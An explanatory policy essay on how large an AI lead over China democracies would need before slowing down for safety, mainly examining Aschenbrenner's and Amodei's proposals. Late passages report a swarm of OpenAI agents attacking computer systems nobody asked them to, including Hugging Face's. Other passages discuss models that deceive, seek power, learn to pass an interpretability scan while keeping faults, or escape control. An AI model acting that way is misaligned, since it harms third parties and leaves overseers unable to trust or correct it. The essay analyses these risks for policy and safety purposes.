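# How large an AI lead democracies would need before slowing down, and when advocates say they should

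## What it means to spend a lead on safety

In AI policy debates, spending a lead on safety means slowing down while ahead. A country or company with the most capable AI systems has some time before a rival matches them, and it can use part of that time to make its systems safer instead of more powerful. People who want the United States and its allies to stay ahead of China in AI often give this option as one of their reasons.

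A lead is how far one country's or developer's most capable AI systems are ahead of a rival's. Writers usually state it in months. For example, if a Chinese developer needs eight months to match what an American developer has today, the American lead is eight months. The most capable AI models at a given time are called frontier models. Spending the lead can mean slowing development or moving staff and computing power to safety work. Either way, the leader accepts that rivals will get closer. Some writers say "burn" or "cash in" instead of "spend."

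### From danger to a lead

Advocates of spending a lead on safety worry about haste because developers lack dependable methods of alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. They worry most about superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, because people might be unable to correct such a system once it was running. If AI systems come to do the research that improves AI, capability may rise very fast, which researchers call an intelligence explosion, and safety work that needs a year might get a few weeks.

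Competitors rush more when the race is close. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk in early 2025 that if the United States and China are "neck and neck at every stage", both will rationally keep pushing because the technology has so much economic and military value. Anyone who proposes American restraint will then be told that China will jump ahead, an objection Amodei considers correct. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, a close race is likely to lead companies to release models sooner and with less testing, and governments to put off safety rules for fear of falling behind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to trail a rival.

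Most of the support for this step is reasoning about incentives. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) credits an early formal model, published by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in 2016, with showing how the value of arriving first can weaken safety incentives. Company heads' public remarks fit the theory. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Hassabis thought he would, and Amodei agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

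Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, start from that exchange and model two firms whose research could cause disaster for both. When the risk is low relative to the profit from further development, each firm keeps going whatever the other does, but when the risk is high, each prefers to stop if the other stops too. A close rival is therefore not always a reason to rush. When the risk is high enough, the difficulty is trusting the other side to stop and seeing quickly whether it has.

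A large lead may push the follower to take more risks, which complicates the case for seeking one. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race and chose between safe and unsafe development. Players who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. If governments behave at all like the players, a large American lead would reduce the pressure on the United States and increase it on China. An accident with a Chinese system could harm everyone, so the follower has to be far enough behind that its risk-taking cannot do great damage before the leader finishes its safety work.

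Advocates argue that a leader that is months ahead can slow down, do the safety work and still arrive first. This works only if followers can't quickly close the gap. Distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another, lets a follower copy part of a leader's progress without repeating the research. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can make up most of it overnight by distilling American models, stealing them or copying research secrets. A leader that pauses is especially exposed because followers can copy its best model while it isn't building a better one.

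Advocates conclude from all this that democracies should build a lead, either by speeding up their own AI development or by slowing their rival's. Amodei told ChinaTalk that some acceleration would be necessary, but that the more a country speeds up, the less time it has to be careful. He therefore favours export controls, which are government limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment abroad, here mainly to China. These controls widen the lead by slowing the rival.

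### Getting the lead and spending it

Advocates want democracies to gain a lead in AI and then spend it by slowing down to work on safety. An official who accepts the case for gaining a lead knows roughly what to do: tighten export controls, catch smugglers, and make distillation harder. But being ahead does not by itself make a country slow down, because the money and military advantage are as attractive to it as to a country level with its rivals. Officials therefore need separate instructions for spending the lead, which critics say advocates seldom provide.

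The second model in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) makes the gap between the two halves precise. Two firms each choose a speed of development, from zero (a pause) to one (a race at full speed). A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed rate *g*, slower than full speed. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. In one possible pattern, called pacing, the follower always races, while the leader races to a chosen distance above the threshold and then pauses until either the threshold or the follower catches up.

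Pacing is only one possible outcome. When the risk of disaster is low enough, racing flat out is an equilibrium whatever the gap between the firms, meaning that neither firm can gain by departing from it. The factors that favour pacing in the model include greater danger, faster safety progress and more patience, but not a larger lead.

The same set-up can be applied to pauses. Let *D* be the leader's distance above the safety threshold and *G* its lead over the follower, both in months of full-speed development. A paused leader waits *D*/*g* months for safety to catch up, and the follower draws level after *G* months, so the leader can finish the wait while still ahead only if *D*/*g* is less than *G*. If *g* is one half and *D* is four months, the wait is eight months. A leader that starts twelve months ahead would then resume with a four-month lead, while one that starts six months ahead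 would be caught with a quarter of the safety gap still open.

How many months of lead are enough therefore depends on how much safety work remains and how quickly it goes. The model is about firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think it might also apply to the United States and China. It also assumes that safety research moves at a fixed speed, whereas people who want to spend a lead expect the leader to speed up that research by moving researchers and computers to it.

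### The six parts of a complete rule

A government that meant to spend its lead, and wanted others to be able to check, would need a rule with six parts.

- How to measure the lead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks on which capabilities a country has to lead, by how much and for how long. The choice of measure can change the answer completely: Parrack sets an American lead of a few months in research and development against a multiyear lead in computing power. Unreleased models are a further problem, since a comparison of public products misses them.
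- How large the lead must be. This is the part that people quote, usually as a number of months or years.
- What event or evidence triggers the slowdown. A stated circumstance in which a developer or country would pause or slow the building of more capable AI is a stopping condition.
- Who decides. A single company cannot spend a country's lead. If one American developer pauses while another is a month behind it, the developer that paused loses its place and the national lead barely moves. Companies in one country do at least answer to the same law, as Amodei pointed out to ChinaTalk, and no such law covers the United States and China together. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposes that government should have the power to block the deployment of models that outside testing shows to be too dangerous. Control over deployment, however, is not control over how fast companies develop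 the next model.
- How much of the lead to spend, and how much to keep. The part kept is the reserve, which leaves the leader still ahead when the slowdown ends.
- What permits resumption. In the pacing pattern of Fudenberg and Koh the leader pauses alone until safety or the rival catches up. If safety catches up first, the leader can move again with its safety work done. If the rival draws level first, the two firms pause together when they are not too far above the safety threshold, and race when they are further above it. A resumption condition should make clear whether a rival's drawing level is a reason to restart.

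The exit criteria for switching from racing to caution are the required lead size, the stopping condition and the resumption condition.

The following invented rule fills all six parts. Every quarter, a federal testing institute estimates how many months the best Chinese developer would need to match the best American model, counting unreleased models, on a fixed set of research tasks. If the estimate is ten months or more, and an American model can complete half of those tasks without human help, the Secretary of Commerce orders every American developer to stop training more capable models. The order may use up six months of the lead, so it lapses when the estimate falls to four. Training may restart earlier if two outside teams, working separately, find every fault the institute deliberately planted in a test copy of the model.

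The figures are arbitrary and each part can be disputed. The institute may misjudge Chinese progress, planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, and a rival that knows about the four-month floor can plan around it. But an outsider could tell on any day whether the rule required a pause and whether the government was obeying it.

Under another invented rule, the United States should be at least fifteen months ahead of China before it slows down. This rule specifies only the size of the lead. If the lead is sixteen months on one test and nine on another, three officials could disagree about whether to pause and all claim to be following the rule. One wants to pause now. Another prefers the test that shows nine months and wants to wait. A third accepts the sixteen months but sees nothing dangerous in present models and so no reason to stop. Even if they agreed to pause, the rule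 doesn't specify how long the pause should last or what would allow them to start again.

### Lead size, capability and evidence of danger

When people say when a leader should slow down, they may mean at a certain size of lead, at a certain level of model capability, or when there is evidence of danger. These criteria are easy to confuse, and they can support different decisions at the same time.

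A large enough lead lets a country slow down without falling behind, but the lead alone is not a reason to slow down. A country could be two years ahead with models too weak to threaten anyone, and most of the time gained by slowing down then would be wasted. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, makes a related criticism of the 2023 calls for a pause. He argues that the models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study during a pause.

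A capability trigger depends on what models can do, such as carry out most AI research unaided or guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Its great advantage is that it can take effect before anything has gone wrong. But it does not depend on the size of the lead, so a model may cross the threshold when the nearest rival is only three weeks behind. A leader with so little time to spare must then either stop anyway or ignore its own threshold. A model with a dangerous ability also won't necessarily use it.

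Evidence of danger concerns how models actually behave, in tests or in the world. When Amodei called in September 2026 for slowing the growth of capabilities, he cited both a capability and evidence of danger. The first was that AI has become much better at building the next generation of AI. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Neither reason concerns the length of a lead over China.

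An evidence trigger also needs a default for the time before the evidence is clear. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that much more significant action might become warranted, but would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". Harlan Stewart, a critic quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology*, answered that this reversed Anthropic's earlier position. In 2023 the company had said it should act as though it might be in a pessimistic scenario unless it had sufficient evidence that it was not. Given the same inconclusive test results, a developer following the 2023 position would take precautions, while one following the 2026 position would carry on.

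A complete rule has to specify what happens when only one trigger is met. The invented ten-month rule requires both a lead and a capability, so a model that crossed the capability line with China four months behind would not cause a pause. A government could instead decide to pause on strong evidence of danger, even without a lead. Amodei allowed for something like this when he told ChinaTalk that a truly convincing demonstration of danger to civilisation might change the behaviour of both superpowers, though he did not think one existed in early 2025. The high-risk case in *Racing to Ruin* is similar, in that neither of two firms has a lead but each is willing to stop as soon as it can see that the other has stopped.

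## Aschenbrenner's two years against two months

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) is an early full statement of the argument that democracies should build a lead in AI and use part of it for safety. Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. According to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), he had since founded an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do intellectual work as well as people can.

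Aschenbrenner thought it plausible that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2027. Hundreds of millions of copies could then fit a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. He expected this intelligence explosion to produce superintelligence by the end of the decade. The lead he cares about is the one democracies hold during that year.

Aschenbrenner makes the case in a passage headed "Maintaining a healthy lead will be decisive for safety", in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*. He expects the intelligence explosion to bring terrible new weapons and AI systems that nobody yet knows how to control. To make those systems safe, the United States may have to slow down "at some critical moments", for example by delaying six months in the middle of the explosion to get more assurance that the next systems are safe. Or it could keep going but use a large fraction of its computing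 power for alignment research. He doubts that any treaty would provide the time, so he thinks it has to come from a lead that an alliance of democracies holds over its adversaries. The alliance could "cash in" parts of that lead if it had to.

### Subtracting six months

Aschenbrenner writes that a two-month lead would leave "no margin at all for safety", and he describes a healthy lead as "say 2 years". In *Lock Down the Labs*, his chapter on security, he writes that a lead of one to two years allows "at least a reasonable margin", while a lead of one to two months allows none.

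Aschenbrenner doesn't subtract the delay from these leads, but each month of a complete stop shortens the lead by a month. A country that is 24 months ahead and stops for six months is still 18 months ahead when it starts again. If it is only two months ahead, its rival catches up after two months and is four months ahead by the end of the delay.

| Lead before the delay | Lead after three months' delay | Lead after six months' delay | Aschenbrenner's description |
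|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 months behind | 5 months behind | no room for safety |
| 2 months | 1 month behind | 4 months behind | no margin for safety |
| 6 months | 3 months | level | none given |
| 9 months | 6 months | 3 months | none given |
| 12 months | 9 months | 6 months | reasonable margin |
| 24 months | 21 months | 18 months | healthy |

The table includes a three-month delay because Aschenbrenner mentions one elsewhere, when he imagines officials deciding whether to put off a training run.

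Aschenbrenner's verdict on the two-month lead rests only partly on arithmetic. A country two months ahead could pause for one month and still be in front, but he expects that it wouldn't, because its leaders would be too afraid of China's own intelligence explosion. It is hard to say how large a lead would end that fear. Officials who believed they were a year ahead, but knew the estimate could be off by eight months, might behave much as if they were four months ahead.

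A two-year lead also leaves less room if developers have to delay more than once. In the chapter *Superalignment*, Aschenbrenner writes that developers will need extremely high confidence in their alignment methods before every tenfold increase in effective computing power, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more chips. He expects at least five such increases during the intelligence explosion. If each of five increases required a three-month delay, the delays would total 15 months. That would reduce a two-year lead to nine months, and a one-year lead would run out after the fourth delay.

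### What the lead would buy

Aschenbrenner sees a delay as useful because he expects AI to do most of the alignment research. Human researchers would first align systems somewhat smarter than themselves, using methods they can already test on current models. If they could trust those systems, they would set millions of copies to work on aligning the next ones. Meanwhile, other copies working on capabilities could get further ahead, and Aschenbrenner suggests one reason is that success in alignment is harder to measure. Slowing capability work would give the human and AI alignment researchers a chance to keep up.

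Redirecting computing power to alignment may use up nearly as much lead as stopping. Aschenbrenner thinks the shortage of computing power for experiments is probably the most important limit on how fast the explosion can go, so a developer that moves much of its computing power to alignment will make slower progress on capabilities. If the change halved the speed of capability work, six months at that pace would use up three months of lead, more than a country two months ahead has. Aschenbrenner doesn't estimate the slowdown, and he describes the share to be redirected variously as "a large fraction" and "a large majority" of computing power.

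Aschenbrenner wants to use the lead for more than alignment. In a note to *Lock Down the Labs*, he lists time to build defences after somebody invents a new weapon of mass destruction, and time for officials to think when events are moving very fast. These would draw on the same months, so a country with a one-year lead that spent six months on alignment would have six left for these two purposes and its reserve.

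### Why he thinks a treaty would fail

A workable treaty would slow both sides and so preserve the lead, which a delay by the leader alone would shrink. Aschenbrenner calls the hope for such a treaty "fanciful". He reasons that any government that takes AI seriously enough to fear it will also have understood its military value, so Washington and Beijing would begin to want restraint at about the same time as they began to believe that being a few months behind could mean staying behind for good.

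The main difficulty is breakout, the arms-control term for one party abandoning an agreement and racing ahead before the others can respond. Aschenbrenner argues that the arms control of the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so a side that cheated by building more would still have faced destruction. If both had disarmed completely, the first to rebuild a few bombs in secret would have dominated the other. He thinks an AI treaty would be like complete disarmament, because a few months of secret work could be enough to win. He also cites the arms limits set after the First World War, including the Washington Naval Treaty, as agreements that reduced stability while technology was changing quickly.

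The strength of the breakout argument depends partly on what a cheater could hide. Aschenbrenner expects the decade's largest training cluster to need about 100 gigawatts, which by his figures is around a fifth of American electricity production. Nobody could build that unnoticed, but a government could more easily hide what it was doing inside existing data centres. He thinks better algorithms or a stolen model could let a country make a lot of progress with those. The argument is therefore fairly strong against a treaty that only limits construction. A treaty that let inspectors see what existing data centres were running would be harder to cheat on, but Aschenbrenner doesn't discuss inspection in the passage.

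A more basic problem is that the same reasoning counts against a delay by one side. China might gain some months by cheating on a treaty, but if the United States paused alone, China would gain every month of the pause without having to cheat. Aschenbrenner can answer that a two-year lead makes this tolerable, but such a lead would also make a treaty more stable, since a cheater would have to make up two years just to draw level. His objection to a treaty has its full force only when the race is close, and his own plan fails then too.

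### When he would offer China a deal

Aschenbrenner would offer China an agreement "if and when it becomes clear that the US will decisively win", because he thinks China would then have no better choice. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety norms and a ban on spreading the technology. He describes a similar offer, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, to a wider group of countries, which would also give up their own superintelligence projects.

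In this order of events, the slowdown probably comes before the deal. The six-month delay falls in the middle of the intelligence explosion, when the outcome may still be in doubt, so China would have no obligation to slow down with the United States. The delay could also postpone the deal. China is supposed to negotiate because it knows it can't win, and its leaders will be less sure of that while the American lead shrinks by a month every month.

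Aschenbrenner gives no test for when victory has become clear. The two governments could easily disagree about when that point had come, and the period just before it would be dangerous. He expects a strong incentive to disable an enemy's AI data centres before the enemy gains a permanent lead, and preventing such an attack is one of his reasons for making the offer. China would also have to trust the American promise. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a couple of years could let the United States destroy even China's nuclear forces without taking significant casualties. Once that was possible, China would have no way to enforce a guarantee of non-interference, and its leaders would know this when deciding whether to wait for the offer.

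*Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the objection further by arguing that presenting AI as a national security contest helps create the dangerous race that Aschenbrenner says he is only describing. If that is right, a public plan to win first and negotiate afterwards could shorten the lead by giving China a reason to invest more and start sooner. Aschenbrenner assumed that China would recognize AGI's importance anyway as the technology improved, so announcing the plan may do little harm. But he also thought China hadn't yet done so in 2024, when an announcement could make the most difference.

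### If a lead of a few months is decisive

Elsewhere in the same chapter, Aschenbrenner writes that if the intelligence explosion is rapid, a lead of "mere months" could decide a military contest, because AI could go from roughly human level to well above it in that time. The first country to get there might be able to shut down its rival's armed forces by hacking alone.

This makes the six-month delay easier to justify for a country two years ahead, because it would still have an 18-month lead, far more than "mere months". If a three-month lead were enough to win, the country could delay for 21 months. On this view, the United States would need to keep only a small part of its lead in reserve and could delay much longer than Aschenbrenner suggests.

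The same claim makes the delay very risky for a country with a smaller lead. If a three-month lead is decisive and the United States is eight months ahead, it could win by continuing, but after a six-month delay it would be only two months ahead and might not win. If it started five months ahead, the same delay would put China one month ahead. That lead would not be decisive, but if the United States had overestimated its own lead by two months, China would be three months ahead and would have a decisive lead.

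A leader who believed Aschenbrenner might also be tempted to put safety off. In the middle of the intelligence explosion, the decisive system could be only a few months away, and the leader might prefer to build it, settle the contest with China, and do the safety work afterwards with no rival to worry about. Aschenbrenner would have to answer that a superintelligence nobody controls is no use to the country that built it, and he does write that losing control could be catastrophic. The choice then depends on how likely the next system is to escape control, compared with how likely the delay is to lose the race, and he doesn't estimate either probability.

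Aschenbrenner says months could be decisive if the intelligence explosion is rapid. In a slower one, a six-month delay would carry less military risk, and there would be more time for safety work without a delay. A fast explosion therefore makes a delay both more necessary and riskier. A lead that would be comfortable in the slow case might be too small in the fast one, so no single number of months can be right for both.

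Aschenbrenner's figures cover leads of up to two months and leads of one to two years, but he gives no verdict on the leads in between, where one matters most. A leader less than six months ahead would fall behind by taking the example six-month delay. A leader seven to eleven months ahead could take the whole delay and still finish one to five months ahead. Whether that is enough depends on how many months count as "mere months".

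### What his rule leaves open

The passage gives a lead size for slowing down and an example of how much of that lead to use, but Aschenbrenner doesn't settle how to measure the lead. At one point he measures it in time, noting that a Chinese model reached the level of OpenAI's GPT-4 more than a year after its release. At another he equates America's advantage in algorithms with having a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times bigger. He doesn't convert between the two measures, and it is difficult to translate months into a gap in capability.

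He is clearer about who should decide. He writes that companies would have to coordinate to use the lead to slow down, and he doesn't trust them to do so. As of 2024, he thought no AI company had shown much willingness to make significant sacrifices for safety. He expects the government to take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028, through a national project with a proper chain of command, though he isn't confident that the project would be competent. He also complains that hardly anyone has worked out what the chain of command should look like.

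The largest gap in Aschenbrenner's proposal is the stopping condition. He says the alliance should use up its lead "if necessary", but he doesn't say what would make it necessary. The closest he comes is a red line suggested in *Superalignment*, that the reasoning a model writes out must always be readable and match what the model is doing. An outsider could check at least whether the reasoning is readable. But he would also be very surprised if a superintelligence still reasoned in English, so a developer that kept to the red line would have to stop before reaching superintelligence. He also allows developers to drop such limits when absolutely necessary.

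He doesn't say what would justify resuming either, beyond wanting more confidence than before. He knows this is missing, and writes that research into what evidence would show the next tenfold step to be safe is among the very highest priorities in alignment. Until someone does that research, a six-month delay is a guess about how long it takes to become confident, and the leader could end it no more confident than at the start.

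Aschenbrenner gives an example of a decision such a rule would have to settle. Alignment tests are giving ambiguous results, with some warning signs about the next model. Officials are considering a three-month delay when they learn that China has stolen the current model and started its own intelligence explosion. The theft has wiped out most or all of the lead, but the warning signs are as worrying as before. He asks what the officials should do but doesn't answer. A rule requiring a minimum lead would have them carry on, while a rule based on evidence of danger might still require them to stop.

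*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes that such a project define risk thresholds in advance and halt development when it crosses one. The leadership and the technical staff could each call an emergency pause. Aschenbrenner prefers judgement, because he thinks the problems will change from week to week and managing them will be more like fighting a war than applying a regulation. He may be right that no list of thresholds would cover everything, but he also expects officials to be under extreme pressure to race, and without a threshold they can always decide that the critical moment hasn't come yet. Rob Bensinger's reply to him is about the lack of a commitment to stop.

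### His forecasts and the lead in 2026

Aschenbrenner's timetable was still plausible in late 2026. He had expected AI systems to begin speeding up AI research noticeably in 2026 or 2027, and in September 2026 Amodei cited AI's improved ability to build its successors as a reason to slow down. Aschenbrenner put the intelligence explosion in 2028 or 2029. On that schedule, democracies have about two years to build whatever lead they intend to use up by slowing down.

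Aschenbrenner's expectations about China have proved less accurate. In 2024 he thought American companies would be years ahead by default if they could protect their secrets, but warned that they would otherwise leak the key breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months. He also thought China might well build larger computing clusters than the United States. Parrack's comparison instead shows a small American lead in research and a much larger one in computing power. The small research lead fits Aschenbrenner's warning about leaks, but theft need not be the cause, since Chinese developers can also distil models that American companies sell openly.

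A research lead of a few months is much closer to the lead Aschenbrenner considered hopeless than to the one he considered healthy. Suppose the best Chinese models at the end of 2026 matched American ones from four months earlier. For that lead to grow to two years by the end of 2028, Chinese developers would have to take two years to cover what American developers had covered in four months. For it to grow to one year, the bottom of his other range, they would have to progress at two-thirds of the American speed.

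## Amodei's one or two years, spent on understanding models

Aschenbrenner wanted six months for safety work but gave no test for when that work would be finished. Less than a year later, Amodei suggested something close to a test in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He wrote that democracies could spend part of a one- or two-year lead getting better at understanding how AI models work internally, and only then build the most powerful ones.

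Amodei wants to advance interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Developers set the conditions of training but don't design the mechanisms that come out of it, so they can't explain in detail why a model does what it does. That makes deception especially hard to rule out. Amodei says that testing a model for deceit by talking to it is like asking someone whether they are a terrorist. A method that read the model's internal activity would not rely on honest answers from the model.

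### Part of a one- or two-year lead

Amodei makes the proposal at the end of the essay, among recommendations for companies and governments. He already supported export controls on chips because he wants democracies to stay ahead of autocracies, and he adds that the controls could create a "security buffer" for interpretability. If democracies have a clear lead as they approach powerful AI, they may be able to "spend" part of it putting interpretability on firmer ground, then proceed to powerful AI and still beat their authoritarian rivals. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone on a task for weeks, and can run as millions of copies.

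Amodei's proposal settles several things that Aschenbrenner left open. The slowdown comes just before powerful AI, the time goes to interpretability research, and the slowdown ends when that research has got far enough. Amodei thinks well-enforced export controls could put democracies one or two years ahead, but he doesn't present that lead as a minimum, so a reader can't tell whether he would slow down with a lead of eight months. He also doesn't say how large a "portion" of the lead to use, so a government could follow his advice by using either three months or twenty months of a two-year lead.

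Amodei expects that without export controls, the United States and China would reach powerful AI at the same time, and he thinks geopolitical pressure would then make any slowdown "essentially impossible". A country level with its rival falls behind as soon as it pauses, and he expects AI to become the main source of military power. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he wrote that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines.

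Amodei may be too pessimistic about a tie. In *Racing to Ruin*, evenly matched firms may both stop when the danger is great enough, and he had told ChinaTalk that convincing evidence might move both superpowers. His claim is most plausible while people still dispute the danger, as he thought they did that April.

### What the "AI MRI" would do

Amodei hopes for a "brain scan" for AI models that would be highly likely to find a wide range of problems, including a tendency to lie or seek power and weaknesses that let users get around a model's safeguards. Developers would scan a model, train it further to fix the problems they found, and scan it again to see whether the training had worked.

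Researchers had made some progress towards this by 2025. Most of the artificial neurons in a language model respond to many unrelated concepts, but a technique called a sparse autoencoder can find combinations of neurons that each correspond to one concept. Anthropic found more than 30 million of these combinations, called features, in a medium-sized model. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so by his estimate most had not yet been found. Anthropic had also traced a few circuits, which are groups of features that show the steps in a model's thinking. For example, when a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas activates the feature for Texas on the way to the answer.

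Diagnosing a model takes more than a list of its concepts. The closest thing to a test of the scan was an exercise in which one team at Anthropic deliberately trained a fault into a model and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools. This is encouraging, but the investigators knew there was a fault to find, and a human had devised it. A scan before the release of powerful AI would have to find faults that nobody had planted, or give good reason to think there were none.

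Amodei also warns developers against overusing the scan. If they trained a model directly on the results, it might learn to pass the scan while its problems remained. Repeatedly using the scan to decide what to fix would cause the same problem more slowly. He wants developers to treat the scan like an exam whose questions are kept hidden from the model.

That advice would be hard to follow during a pause that uses up a lead. A developer with six months to spend would want to scan and retrain as often as possible, because the rival would get closer with every failed scan. A clean result on the tenth attempt would be much weaker evidence of safety than one on the first.

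### The date and the standard

In April 2025, Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei's own forecast was more cautious. He would "bet strongly" that interpretability could reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or by sometime between 2030 and 2035. He also thought powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

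Whether a lead of one or two years is enough depends heavily on which of these dates is right. Suppose American developers could build powerful AI at the end of 2027 but waited for a working MRI, while Chinese developers did not slow down. If Anthropic met its goal, the wait would be short or unnecessary. If the MRI started working at the end of 2028, a two-year lead would have shrunk to one year and a one-year lead would be gone. If it started working in April 2030, five years after the essay, China would have had powerful AI for four months even if it had started two years behind.

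The plan therefore needs the MRI to arrive well before the dates Amodei felt confident about. His forecast doesn't rule that out, and a slowdown that moved researchers and computers to interpretability would bring the MRI sooner. But he doesn't estimate how much sooner, and without that estimate nobody can work out how long a lead the plan requires.

The standard for success is also hard to apply. Nobody knows how many problems a model has, so nobody can tell when a scan has detected most of them. Testers can avoid this difficulty by planting the faults themselves, because they then know the total. But if a scan finds 19 out of 20, the one it misses might still be the tendency to deceive. Amodei thought the field was too young for governments to make such scans compulsory, since it wasn't clear what a law should require companies to do. For the same reason, a government couldn't yet have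 issued an order that made the MRI the condition for resuming.

In footnote 10 of the essay, Amodei adds that interpretability is not the only safeguard he means. This makes the plan more robust, because democracies could use their lead to develop other protections if interpretability fell short. It also makes it harder to tell when the slowdown should end. If interpretability was still unreliable but the other safeguards looked good, one official could argue for starting again and another for waiting, and both could cite the essay.

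### The doubt in footnote 11

Amodei writes that democracies could spend part of their lead and still defeat their adversaries. In a footnote, however, he says he is "quite skeptical" that even companies in democracies could slow down for safety, because AI is worth so much money. He compares fighting the market to trying to stop a freight train with your toe.

If he is right, a lead over China removes only one of two obstacles to slowing down. An American company that paused alone would still lose its place to American competitors, however far behind China was. Export controls don't solve this problem, because they slow only Chinese companies.

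Amodei thinks a slowdown would be "just barely possible" if "truly compelling evidence" of the dangers of autonomous AI emerged. In April 2025 he didn't believe such evidence existed, and he thought interpretability was the most likely way to find it.

This reasoning is circular. Companies won't slow down without evidence, the evidence probably has to come from interpretability, and interpretability needs the time that a slowdown would provide. The circle can be broken because catching a model in a deception takes a much less complete tool than showing that a model has no tendency to deceive. An early, incomplete tool could supply the evidence for a slowdown, which would give researchers time to build a better one. But the slowdown would then depend on finding that evidence. If none turned up, the footnote suggests that companies would not use any of the lead to slow down, however long it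 was.

### How the idea changed from essay to essay

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei had proposed an "entente", in which a coalition of democracies would gain a clear, even if temporary, advantage in powerful AI by securing its chip supply, developing AI quickly and keeping chips from its rivals. The coalition would use the advantage to achieve military superiority and would offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. Amodei doesn't say how large the lead should be or when the coalition should slow down. He wants the lead for bargaining power and doesn't propose using any of it for safety research. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, called the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American national security interests.

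*On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) followed the success of cheap and capable models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. Amodei judges that DeepSeek had come close to American models seven to ten months older. This is an estimate of the existing lead, not of how large a lead democracies need, and he again names no condition for slowing down. He argues that a temporary lead might become a lasting one, because AI systems can help to build better AI systems. Democracies would then give up more by using their lead to slow down, as they would in Aschenbrenner's account of a rapid intelligence explosion.

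Amodei returned to the idea of spending a lead in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He calls stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would keep going, but he thinks a slight slowdown is possible. Denying chips to autocracies could hold them back for a few years, and democracies could use that buffer to build powerful AI more carefully. He doesn't give a more precise lead size than "a few years", or a milestone, such as a working MRI for AI models, that would show when the buffer had served its purpose.

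The essay does make stronger government action conditional on evidence of imminent and concrete danger, the requirement that Harlan Stewart criticised. Amodei adds that people must also know enough about the danger to write rules with a chance of addressing it. This is harder to satisfy than the requirement in footnote 11, since a model caught lying might be compelling evidence of danger even if its developers did not know what rule would prevent the next case.

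By September 2026 Amodei thought the time to slow down had come. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it provided "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability. Anthropic's policy paper of May 2026 also uses a range of one to two years. In 2025 one or two years had been the gap between democracies and China, but Amodei was now referring to extra time for developers to work on alignment. If the United States slowed down alone to gain two extra years, it would use up all of a two-year lead.

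Amodei argues that other developers should slow down too. He proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the speed of progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He says a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice the American lead. This is a considerable change from 2025, when he expected to use some of that lead to make time for safety work. His plan now depends on agreement with China, or on a slowdown mild enough for export controls to offset.

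### The evidence that arrived

One of Amodei's reasons for calling for a slowdown was the attack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents on outside computer systems. This was the "smoking gun" of footnote 11, though it came from a different source than he had expected, since the agents' actions were visible without any scan of their internal workings. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably to his proposal.

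Anthropic then took a small step by itself. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company delayed its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks to allow time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Anthropic also began a trial of waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable.

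Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. That counts a little against the comparison with a freight train, though one day's trading after a six-week delay is a poor guide to how investors would treat a delay of a year. Karpf had also pointed out in September that Anthropic was winning the AI race. A company in the lead can accept a six-week delay more easily than one struggling to catch up, so the delay is only weak evidence that the others would do the same.

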